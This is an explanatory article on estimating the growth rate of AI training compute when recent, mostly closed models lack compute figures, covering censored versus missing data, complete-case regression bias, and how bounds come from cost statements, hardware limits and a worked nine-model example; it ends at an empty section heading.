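# Estimating growth in AI training compute when some models have a known release date but no compute figure

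## Growth estimates and the models without a compute figure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5.0 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,600 times as much. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters of AI capabilities often start from how fast training compute has grown.

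Analysts estimate the growth rate from a list of models with release dates and compute figures. A compute figure is a value for a model's training compute, whether the developer published it or outsiders estimated it. Many models, called unreported models here, have a known release date but no compute figure. The recent ones are mostly closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. An analyst can drop the unreported models, use whatever partial knowledge exists about them, or fill in plausible values, and this choice can change the estimated growth rate.

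### From release dates to a growth factor

The usual method is a straight line through logarithms. If model i came out t_i years after some starting date and took C_i FLOP, the analyst fits

log10 C_i = a + b·t_i + e_i

where a is the level of the trend at the starting date, b is the yearly slope and e_i is the model's distance from the line. Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. The logarithm is there because compute grows by multiplication. A quantity that rises by the same multiple every year makes a straight line on a log scale, and b is then the number of powers of ten (orders of magnitude, or OOMs) that compute gains in a year.

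Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. The doubling time T solves 10^(bT) = 2, so T = 0.301/b years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. GPT-3 and Grok 4 provide a crude two-point check. The base-10 logarithms of their training compute are 23.49 and 26.70, and their releases are 5.1 years apart, so b is about 0.63, the annual growth factor is about 4.2, and the doubling time is a little under six months.

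According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which the dashboard also gives as 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and a doubling every 5.2 months. These figures agree: 10^0.7 is 5.0, and 0.301/0.7 is 0.43 years. A separate Epoch AI summary from September 2026 gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, equivalent to a slope of 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. Compounded over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the upper rate by about 7,800.

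The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. In an earlier report with data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1× a year since 2010 among "notable" models, meaning those that were highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, mattered historically or had significant use. Growth was 5.3× a year for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. For notable language models since June 2017 it was 9.5× a year, which Epoch AI attributed to a low starting point and a period of catching up. Short windows give much less precise estimates than long ones. For notable models after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. Compute figures are also scarcest for recent years, which makes recent growth especially hard to estimate.

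A later regression by Epoch AI on notable models handles missing compute figures in the usual way, by dropping the models that lack them and fitting the trend to the rest. Statisticians call this complete-case analysis. Epoch AI started from a database of over 2,700 models, kept the notable ones from after 2010, and removed any that lacked a publication date or a compute value, which left 428. The results table gives growth of 4.7× a year with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although the sentence at the top of the same page gives 4.4×. The interval comes from the standard error of the slope, so it reflects how widely the 428 models scatter around the trend line but makes no allowance for the models Epoch AI removed.

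The retained figures vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Estimation* documentation explains that developers often do not report compute in a usable form, and Epoch AI then estimates it from other evidence. It labels each record by its likely error. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. On the log scale, those are errors of up to about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the last of which equals two years of growth at the headline rate. These errors add noise to the trend, but they need not change its slope much if they are too high as often as too low. Missing figures are a different problem, and the first step is to establish what kind of missing data they are.

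### Censored, missing and truncated

A value is *censored* when outsiders don't know it exactly but can bound it. It is right-censored if they know only a lower bound. This is the common case for large closed models, where an analyst may be able to say that training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP but not how much more. A value is left-censored if they know only an upper bound, as when a developer states that a training run stayed below some reporting threshold. It is interval-censored if they know both bounds.

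A model's training compute is *missing* when its release date is known but no bound narrows the compute beyond what is physically and financially possible.

A model is *truncated* when it is absent from the dataset, release date included. Truncation is harder to notice because it leaves no blank cell. Models that developers train but never announce are truncated in every public dataset. Published models are also truncated if the dataset's maintainers never entered them. Epoch AI's projections of how many models will pass various compute thresholds count only publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate. For thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, it warns that the total number of published models could easily be four times higher. The difference includes both unreported models and models that never entered the dataset.

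These terms describe how much is known about a value, while missing-data mechanisms describe why it is absent. Let R equal 1 if a model has a compute figure and 0 if it does not, let Y be the logarithm of its true compute, and let X be everything the dataset records about it, such as release date, developer and whether the weights are open.

- *Missing completely at random*: the probability that R = 1 is the same for every model, whatever its X and Y. Example: a spreadsheet fault wipes the compute cell of every tenth model in an arbitrary order.
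- *Missing at random*: the probability depends on X, but once X is taken into account it does not depend on Y. Example: closed developers withhold compute more often than open ones do, and among closed models a small training run is as likely to go undisclosed as a large one.
- *Missing not at random*: the probability still depends on Y after X is taken into account. Example: a developer publishes compute for its small models and withholds it for its largest, all released in the same year.

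The term "missing at random" is unhelpful, because it covers even very lopsided patterns of disclosure as long as recorded facts account for them. An analyst who conditions on those facts can leave the reasons for non-disclosure out of the model, and statisticians then call the gap ignorable. If the figures are "missing not at random", the analyst has to assume how disclosure depends on compute itself, and can't derive that assumption from the models that have compute figures.

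### How large the gap is and where it lies

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives the most direct count of models without a compute figure. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 35 open-weight (anyone can download the weights) and 27 closed, with an evidence cutoff of 12 August 2026. Its compute values come from Epoch AI, Our World in Data's processed version of the same series and, where appropriate, developers' release reports. Compute figures exist for 43 of the 62 systems, leaving 19 without one.

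| Access | Systems | With a compute figure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 19 |

The 19 models without a compute figure include every closed release from 2026 in the record. The unreported models are therefore at the recent end of the trend line, where it is most sensitive, and come from the developers most people mean when they talk about the frontier.

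The percentages are weak evidence about systems outside Costa's record. He calls it an audit sample, "not a census", and lists four systems he knew of from before the cutoff that it omits. He chose systems for their historical or current importance and for having the records he needed to relate compute to METR's task horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time). Of the 62 systems, 43 have a compute figure, 26 have a task horizon, and 7 have both, so every system has at least one. None of the open-weight systems has a task horizon. If Costa in effect included only systems with at least one of the two, every open-weight system in the record had to have a compute figure, and the 35 out of 35 is little evidence about open-weight models in general. The same filter would have excluded closed models with neither, so the share of closed models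 without a compute figure could well be higher than 19 in 27.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, provides counts that do not depend on this sample. It draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models and counts 95 for 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. The 428 models in the Epoch AI regression, all of which have compute figures, include 22 from 2025: three from OpenAI, one from Google (a weather model) and four from Alibaba. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the regression's list stops in early September 2025 and Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database retroactively. Even so, the regression includes few 2025 models from OpenAI and Google, and two of the three from OpenAI are its open-weight gpt-oss releases.

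The record for the largest run supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then fourteen months old, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, it would have been about seven times as large by that date. Perhaps nobody had trained anything larger, or larger runs may exist without a compute figure.

Much of this comes down to what developers choose to disclose. For recent years, Stanford HAI notes, U.S. models have not directly reported their training compute, so trends rest on estimates from outside. The raw material for those estimates is also getting scarcer: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Parameter counts already show what this can do to a trend. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion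 for three years, and the survey's own reading is that the flat line probably understates real growth, because the frontier laboratories stopped reporting. (The survey's figure of 3.3× a year, which is easily mistaken for a training-compute trend, is growth in the world's total capacity of AI chips.)

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which concern compute, for one flagship model each. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI models to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run. The average score on the nine compute indicators was 26%. IBM and Writer scored 100%, DeepSeek 44%, Google 11%, and OpenAI and Anthropic zero.

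Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and AI21 Labs all had open-weight flagships in the index, and none of them disclosed final-run compute to the index's standard, yet Costa's coverage of open-weight systems is complete. Both findings can hold if compute figures include outsiders' estimates. A developer that publishes a model's weights reveals the model's size and often says how much training data it used, which is usually enough for an outsider to estimate compute. Open and closed models in the trend data therefore differ mainly in how easily outsiders can estimate their compute, and much less in whether developers published it.

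Costa concludes that the gap is "unlikely to be ignorable". He argues that disclosure varies with access, developer practice and time, so treating absent compute as random would turn a pattern of institutional behaviour into a statistical assumption. This rules out missing completely at random, but it does not establish missing not at random. A dataset can record access, developer and date, and if the gap depended on those alone, it would be ignorable for an analyst who conditioned on them. Missing not at random would also require larger runs to be less likely to have a figure than smaller runs of the same year, developer and access type.

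Some evidence supports that step, but none of it is decisive. Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to use the most compute come from the most opaque developers, and they suggest that companies may treat compute as a competitive advantage worth hiding. That motive should get stronger as runs get larger. But the observation is about differences between developers, which a dataset can record. By contrast, AI21 Labs disclosed a training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, small by frontier standards, and disclosed no compute at all in 2025, so size cannot be the only reason developers withhold compute figures.

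None of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's record has a compute figure, which may matter more in practice than the choice between the two labels. Even an analyst who assumes the figures are missing at random needs comparable models with figures to estimate from. Any estimate for these releases therefore has to come from older closed models, open-weight models, or evidence outside the dataset.

Costa does not fit a correction for the missing compute figures. He asks anyone who publishes a dated forecast to state its model of missingness, and he recommends disclosing compute with uncertainty bounds. He accepts that a trend against release date can be useful when compute is absent, provided the forecaster does not present a narrow uncertainty band as if it accounted for the missing figures. These requirements concern reporting, so an analyst who has to estimate a growth factor from the existing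 data still needs a method. The methods are easier to compare on a small set of numbers.

### The nine-model example

The following dataset is invented. It has nine models released over five years, six with compute figures and three without.

| Release year | Compute figure (log10 FLOP) | Unreported models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | |
| 1 | 24.3 | |
| 2 | 24.6 | |
| 3 | 25.4 | |
| 4 | 25.6 | A: known to exceed 26.0 |
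| 5 | 26.1 | B: known to exceed 26.5; C: nothing known |

The compute figures for models A and B are right-censored, and the figure for C is missing. None of the nine models is truncated, since all have release dates. The three unreported models fall in the last two years, to match the real pattern.

Complete-case analysis uses the six models in the middle column. Their mean release year is 2.5 and their mean log compute is 24.917. The slope is the sum of the products of each model's deviations from the two means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in year:

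b = 8.85 / 17.5 = 0.506

The intercept is 24.917 − 0.506 × 2.5 = 23.65. The growth factor is 10^0.506 = 3.2 per year, and the doubling time is 0.301/0.506 = 0.595 years, or about seven months. The six points lie close to the line, with a residual standard deviation of 0.17. The standard error of the slope is 0.040, which with four degrees of freedom gives a 90% interval of 2.6 to 3.9 for the growth factor.

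On the fitted line, a typical model has a log compute of 25.68 in year 4 and 26.18 in year 5. The lower bounds on log compute for A and B are both 0.32 above the line, so each model used at least twice the trend value for its year. The fitted growth rate of 3.2× a year doesn't take either model into account.

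## Deciding whether a model is censored or missing

A model with no reported compute figure is censored if some evidence sets a bound on its training compute, and missing otherwise, even if outsiders believe it is large. This matters because a bound changes the fitted trend, while a missing value changes it only through assumptions the analyst adds.

### One framework for exact, censored and missing values

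Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, treat exact, rounded, censored and missing values as cases of coarse data, in which the analyst observes a set of values that contains the true one. According to *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods* (Van der Burg, Böhringer and colleagues, 2025), a value is observed exactly if the set is a single point, and missing if the set contains every value the variable could take. Anything in between, including a censored value, is properly coarsened.

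For training compute, the set is a range of log10 FLOP values. In the nine-model example, the set is all values above 26.0 for model A, all values above 26.5 for model B, and all values for model C.

Ignoring a known bound can increase bias. Van der Burg and colleagues started from a cancer dataset in which some trials graded a risk factor as absent, focal or substantial, and others recorded only "present". An analyst who codes "present" as missing discards the fact that the true grade is not "absent". In their simulations, methods that kept filled-in values within the known set of possible grades consistently had lower bias than methods that ignored it. They studied a categorical explanatory variable, so the size of the improvement doesn't carry over to compute trends, but coding a model as missing when its compute has a known bound discards the same kind of information.

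### Why a missing value adds nothing to the fit

Maximum likelihood picks the trend line that maximizes the product of one factor per model. For a model with an exact compute figure, the factor is the height of the trend's bell curve at that figure. Trangucci's *Missing data lecture 9* gives the factor for a coarsened value, one known only to lie within some set, as the integral of the curve over that set. This is the probability that the compute of a model released on that date would fall inside the set if the line were correct.

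Under the complete-case line from the nine-model example, which has a residual standard deviation of 0.17, model A has about a 3% probability of exceeding 26.0, and model B has about the same probability of exceeding 26.5. A steeper line would raise both probabilities, so including these two models raises the estimated growth rate (the fit with both included is in the section on censored regression). Model C's factor in the likelihood is the probability that its compute has any value at all, which is 1 for any slope, intercept or scatter. Treating C as "right-censored, bound unknown" therefore gives the same fit as dropping it.

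Software for censored data requires an analyst who marks C as right-censored to enter a limit, which then counts as evidence in the fit. If the analyst enters 26.1, the largest compute figure of that year, C's factor on the complete-case line is about 0.7. If the analyst uses B's bound of 26.5 instead, the factor is about 0.03 and C affects the slope as much as B does, even though neither limit comes from information about C.

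The equivalence with dropping holds only if non-disclosure is ignorable. Heitjan and Rubin give two conditions for ignorability. The first is that the data are *coarsened at random*, which means that, given what the dataset records, every value inside the observed set was equally likely to produce that set. When the set is the whole line, this is the condition that values are missing at random. The second is that the parameters of the disclosure process are distinct from those of the trend.

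If disclosure does depend on compute, C's factor becomes

∫ q(y) f(y) dy

where f is the trend's bell curve for C's release date and q(y) is the probability that a developer withholds the compute of a model of size y. If q is constant, it comes out of the integral and leaves the slope alone. Suppose instead that developers withhold 90% of compute figures above the complete-case line's year-5 value and 10% of those below it. C's factor is then 0.50 on that line and 0.77 on a line one standard deviation higher in that year, so C now favours faster growth. But the whole effect comes from the 90% and the 10%, which the analyst made up. An analyst may well want to test such assumptions, but they are assumptions about disclosure and should not go into the dataset as bounds.

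### Detection limits and publication decisions

Much of the standard advice on censored measurements comes from laboratories. Unlike a missing compute figure, a laboratory measurement is censored because it falls below a known limit. *Multiple linear regression modeling with values below a lower limit of quantification* (Hafermann, Yokota and colleagues, 2026) describes a German health study that measured C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The laboratory could not measure concentrations below 0.6 mg/l precisely enough, so it reported them as "<0.6" for 26% of participants.

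Hartgers and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of regression methods when immunological measurements are constrained by detection limits*, point out that an analyst cannot treat values below a detection limit as missing at random. That is right if the cell is blank, since only low values are left blank and the gap is therefore non-ignorable. If the laboratory instead writes "<0.6", every concentration below the limit gets the same entry, so the data are coarsened at random and the gap is ignorable.

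A developer's decision not to publish a compute figure does not depend on whether the model's compute exceeds a fixed limit. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, puts both Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI calculated the Llama figure directly from the model's known parameter count and dataset size, but inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores because OpenAI disclosed too little for a direct calculation. The largest model on the list, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, has a high-precision estimate based on its training time, its hardware and xAI's statements.

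Tobit regression, the standard form of censored regression, assumes a known censoring limit, as Hafermann and colleagues note. In a laboratory, the measuring instrument determines that limit. The analyst has to find a separate bound for each closed model, and some models will have none.

### Models that are probably large

Many analysts will still want to treat closed frontier models as right-censored, and they have a reasonable case because the developers have enormous amounts of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, a roughly 17-fold increase. Wan and colleagues also observed a link between opacity and heavy compute use. Treating a flagship model from such a company as a complete unknown seems to ignore this evidence.

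Right-censoring a model at a given level assigns zero probability to everything below it, so a belief that the model probably exceeded that level is not enough to justify censoring it there. Leading developers do release models that used less compute than one would guess. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the same month as Grok-3. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments about Claude's cost to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the top of that range is less than a quarter of Grok-3's figure. Epoch AI's central estimate, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also lower than its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced fourteen months earlier. Someone who assumed that any leading closed model of early 2025 had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have entered a false bound for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

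A false bound distorts the estimate more than a noisy figure does, because the fit cannot discount it and it sits at the recent end of the trend, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. An analyst who believes a model is probably large can still express that belief as a distribution of plausible values, as later sections describe, leaving some probability that the model is ordinary.

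### Sorting real entries

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models, 25 with a training compute figure and eight without. All eight come from OpenAI or Google. The accompanying notes are detailed enough to classify several entries as censored or missing under the rule.

| Entry | Evidence | Lower bound (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Developer reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ | – | – | Exact |
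| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Developer's comments on cost | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Interval-censored |
| GPT-4.1 | Performance and available hardware | 10²⁵ | None | Right-censored, if one accepts the judgement |
| o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini | Small size | None | 10²⁵ | Left-censored, if one accepts the judgement |
| Models not ruled out, with an estimate | Error band spans 10²⁵ | None | None | Uncertain compute figure |
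| Models not ruled out, without an estimate | Leaderboard rank and developer's resources | None | None | Missing |

The GPT-4.1 entry needs some care because newer models tend to get more performance out of the same compute. Epoch AI places GPT-4.1 above 10²⁵ FLOP because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 6×. It had the same concern about Gemini 2.0 Pro, and declined to infer that model's compute from benchmark scores because it came out later than the others and its true compute would probably be lower than the scores implied.

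Accepting the bound seems defensible because it leaves a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.1 could have used less than a sixth as much compute and still have passed 10²⁵. Accepting it is still a judgement, and Epoch AI labels the bound speculative.

The lower bound of 10²⁵ FLOP also adds very little to a frontier trend. A straight line through GPT-3 and Grok 4 on the log scale reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. The bound is about 35 times lower. Unless models scatter very widely around the line, the probability of exceeding such a bound is close to 1 for every plausible slope, so treating GPT-4.1 as censored has almost the same effect on the fit as treating it as missing. All eight models on the list without a compute figure share this bound, because 10²⁵ was the threshold Epoch AI set out to check. An analyst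 interested in growth would want to know how much higher a bound the evidence supports.

The "not ruled out" rows cover 22 further models that Epoch AI believes fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. Some have a compute estimate whose error band crosses the threshold, and those belong in the data as uncertain compute figures. The rest have no estimate and are missing. Coding any of the 22 as right-censored would place them above the threshold, contrary to Epoch AI's belief, and coding them as left-censored would treat that belief as a known upper limit.

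An older list raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 "unconfirmed" ones that might exceed it. To compile the 86, the researchers took models from 2022 onwards with unknown compute, removed those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, removed fine-tuned versions of other models, and then ruled out by hand any that looked too small. They accept that some of the remainder may still fall below 10²³, so entering all 86 as right-censored at that value could be wrong.

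The size filters don't provide a bound on compute either. Training compute for a language model is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model that just passed both filters would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/500 of the threshold. When both numbers are known, an outsider can usually estimate compute directly, and the model is no longer unconfirmed. The 86 models therefore count as missing, except any for which an analyst finds separate evidence.

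A model's status can change as evidence comes in. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues named Claude 3 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as notable models whose compute was unknown. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimated Claude 3 Opus's compute at 1.6 × 10²⁵ and judged that Sora's exceeded 10²⁵. Recording the date of the evidence alongside the bound helps others reproduce an old fit.

### Bounds and error bands

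A compute estimate with an error band differs from an interval-censored value, although both have a lower and an upper number. The ranges behind Epoch AI's confidence labels (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 either way on the log scale) are 90% intervals. If the labels are well calibrated, about one true value in ten lies outside its band, and values near the centre are more likely than values near the edge. Interval censoring gives no central estimate, and the likelihood excludes every value outside the limits.

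Treating an estimate's error band as a censoring interval causes problems for both speculative and confident estimates. Suppose a speculative estimate of 26.2 for a model released in year 5 of the example becomes an interval from 24.7 to 27.7. The complete-case line gives a probability of almost 1 that a model from that year falls inside this interval, so the estimate has almost no effect on the fit. A confident estimate's band extends only 0.5 on each side. If the true value is in the one-in-ten tail outside that band, the hard limits force the line towards a range that doesn't contain it. Estimates with error bands should stay in the data as estimates, ideally with a larger error variance for the less certain ones.

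The labels may also overstate the error in compute. One label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the most uncertain of the three. A model with a well-documented compute figure and a guessed dataset size can therefore be labeled "Speculative".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in Epoch AI's list with both an interval and a value. The value, 3.4 × 10²⁵, is almost exactly the midpoint of the interval on the log scale (3.3 × 10²⁵), so it adds no evidence beyond the interval, and the analyst should use only one of them. The interval is the better choice if the cost statement rules out values outside it, which depends on how Epoch AI converted dollars into operations.

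### Where bounds come from

Cost statements are among the more useful sources because they can set both upper and lower limits on compute. Epoch AI's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rests on comments suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". A rough conversion shows how imprecise such limits are. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s running at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that training achieves) performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. If the cost could be anywhere from $20 million to $50 million, the rental price from $1.50 to $3 an hour, and utilisation from 30% to 50%, the result ranges from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. These limits differ from Epoch AI's at both ends and, unlike Epoch AI's, allow values below 10²⁵. If the stated cost includes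 failed runs and experiments, it sets only an upper limit on the compute used in the final run.

Comparisons with other models can also produce bounds, but any error in the reference figure carries over to the bound. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵. It entered that number as the model's compute, although by its own reasoning the number is a lower bound. The 40% claim is consistent with this number if GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well within the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute.

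Comparisons of quality are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI places Sora above 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than that, and because OpenAI had more computing resources. Epoch AI also infers that an image generator probably used less compute than Stable Diffusion 3, which used less than 10²³ FLOP, if it was released within a year of that model and performs worse. Both inferences assume that the developers being compared were about equally efficient. The one-year limit reduces distortion from general algorithmic progress, but not from differences between companies.

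Legal thresholds are less useful than they look. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 52 of the Act, in the text hosted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have published one as of early October 2026. It also did not name the developers to which its AI Office sent formal questions about safety and security on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

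A published list of models with systemic risk would not prove that every model on it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it can also designate models on other criteria, such as the number of users, scalability or access to tools. A model above the threshold could also be missing from the list, because the Act lets its developer argue that it poses no systemic risk. If the list gave the reason for each entry, models listed for their compute would be right-censored at 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 had already used 50 times that amount in 2025.

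Hardware ceilings provide upper bounds. Training compute cannot exceed the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times utilisation, times the length of the run. For 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with 50% utilisation over 180 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × (180 × 86,400) = 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

On the log scale this is 26.89. It is a ceiling only if every input is at its highest credible value. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, so 50% is the top of the normal range but not a physical limit. The peak speed depends on the number format, and chips typically run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

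The length of the run is less certain. Epoch AI argues that developers should not train for longer than about 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2), because a run that starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. The ceiling rises to 1.1 × 10²⁷ for a run of 8.6 months and to 1.9 × 10²⁷ for one of 14.2 months.

The number of chips is usually the weakest input. Outsiders may know roughly how many a company uses in total, but not how many it devoted to one run. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them for 180 days at 50% utilisation would perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 34 times Grok 4's total. The real figure must be far lower, since about half of OpenAI's compute that year served its users, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final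 training runs. But those shares are estimates, so multiplying the ceiling by them makes it an estimate too. The chip count must also match the dates of the run. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, so a year-end count would make the ceiling much too high for a model trained that spring.

If the analyst established the 100,000-chip ceiling for model C, C would formally be left-censored at 26.89. But the complete-case line predicts 26.18 for that year, more than four standard deviations lower, so C's factor would still be very nearly 1. Most hardware ceilings will be too loose to affect the estimate, but they are worth recording because they are often the only upper bounds available.

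### Looking for bounds on one side only

If analysts look for bounds only on models they already think are large, the estimate can be too high even when every bound is true.

Suppose twelve models come out in the same year. Four have exact compute figures that average to the true trend value. The other eight are unreported, with four above the trend value and four below. An analyst investigates only the four impressive ones and correctly establishes that they exceed the trend value, so the other four count as missing. If the scatter is known, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that year's level is 0.51 standard deviations too high, or about 22% in compute with the example's scatter of 0.17. The estimate would have been correct if the analyst had also established that the other four lie below the trend value, because the two sets of bounds would have cancelled. Unreported models cluster in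 the most recent years, so overestimating the level there also makes the slope too steep.

In Heitjan and Rubin's terms, the data are not coarsened at random, because a large model is more likely than a small one to receive a bound instead of being left blank. Heitjan's *Ignorability and coarse data* (1993) reanalysed a similar medical case, the survival times of patients waiting for a heart transplant at Stanford. A patient who received a transplant had survived at least until the operation, so the recorded bound was correct. Heitjan still found significant evidence that this censoring was not ignorable, and that transplantation was more beneficial than earlier analyses had suggested.

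Importing Epoch AI's list unchanged would produce this bias, because it would add eight lower bounds and no upper bounds from the small reasoning models. The list is meant to identify models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and all eight entries without a compute value have a lower bound. The small reasoning models have no entries, and their upper bound appears only in a note on o1. Leaving them out is reasonable given the list's purpose, but it makes the list a poor sample of bounds for a growth estimate.

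The analyst should search for both a lower and an upper bound on the training compute of every unreported model, with the same effort and standard of evidence, and record the searches that found nothing. For small models, upper bounds are most likely to come from cost statements and hints about parameter counts. If the searches find only lower bounds, the analyst should fit the trend with and without them and publish both growth factors.

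## Dropping models without a compute figure

Dropping the unreported models doesn't bias the estimated growth rate if the remaining models stay, on average, at the same distance from the true trend throughout the period. An analyst can therefore lose most of the large models and still estimate growth correctly, but losing even a few can bias the estimate if that average distance changes over time.

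### When complete-case analysis gives the right slope

Suppose the trend line log10 C = a + b·t + e describes all models, with errors e that average zero at every date. Complete-case analysis uses only the models with figures (R = 1). Their average log compute at date t is

E(log10 C | t, R = 1) = a + b·t + m(t)

where m(t) is the mean error among models with figures released at that date. Least squares fits a line to the whole right-hand side, so the estimated slope is, on average, b plus the slope of m(t). If m(t) is constant, the level of the line is off but the growth factor is right. If m(t) falls by 0.05 a year, the estimated slope is 0.05 too low.

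At any date, the amount by which the models with figures fall short of the average for all models is

shortfall = (share of models without a figure) × (mean log compute of models without a figure − mean log compute of models with one)

and m(t) is minus this amount. The shortfall can grow because developers withhold more figures or because the models they withhold become larger relative to the rest.

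If disclosure depends only on release date, the gap in the second bracket is zero on average and so is m(t). Even if every model from 2020 had a figure and only one in ten from 2025 did, the slope would still be unbiased, though less precise. Little (1992), in *Regression with Missing X's*, notes that complete-case analysis remains valid when missingness depends on the explanatory variables. *When not to use multiple imputation* extends this to missing outcomes, showing that the coefficients are unbiased if missingness does not depend on the outcome and the regression model is correct. In a compute trend, the outcome is log compute and the explanatory variable is release date. As with model C earlier, the dropped models would have added nothing to the fit.

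Dropping models without a compute figure requires the regression model to be correct, which is easy to overlook. If growth sped up in 2024 and most later models have no figure, a single straight line fitted to the rest will mainly reflect the earlier, slower growth, even if disclosure was random.

Disclosure can also depend on something the dataset records but the regression leaves out. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, give the example of regressing young people's depression scores on their cannabis use, which is missing for some of them. If the mother's substance use predicts both the depression score and whether the cannabis answer is missing, a complete-case regression that omits it is biased. Adding it to the regression removes the bias. The usual compute trend regression includes only the date, so it omits access type (open-weight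 or closed). This can cause the same kind of bias, since closed models less often have a compute figure and probably tend to be larger.

Complete-case analysis is generally biased if, among models of the same date and type, disclosure depends on compute itself. In a small demonstration, Little used a survey of 294 people in Los Angeles to regress a depression score on log income and three other variables. He then deleted about half the income values in three different ways and refitted the regression to the complete cases.

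| Data used | Coefficient on log income | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 294 people | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| Income deleted at random | −0.95 | 0.37 |
| Income deleted more often for high incomes | −0.86 | 0.49 |
| Income deleted more often for high depression scores | −0.11 | 0.28 |

The second and third estimates differ from the original by less than one standard error. The last is close to zero because those deletions removed people according to the outcome. Little deleted data in each way only once and warns against generalising from the numbers, but theory predicts the same pattern.

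The estimated growth rate can still be correct when the largest models are missing. If developers withheld compute figures for the largest third of their models every year, m(t), the average deviation of the remaining models from the true trend, would be negative but constant. The fitted line would then be too low but have the correct slope. If they instead withheld figures for every model above a fixed size, m(t) would fall as the trend approached that size, and measured growth would slow down.

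### An illustration with the audit's proportions

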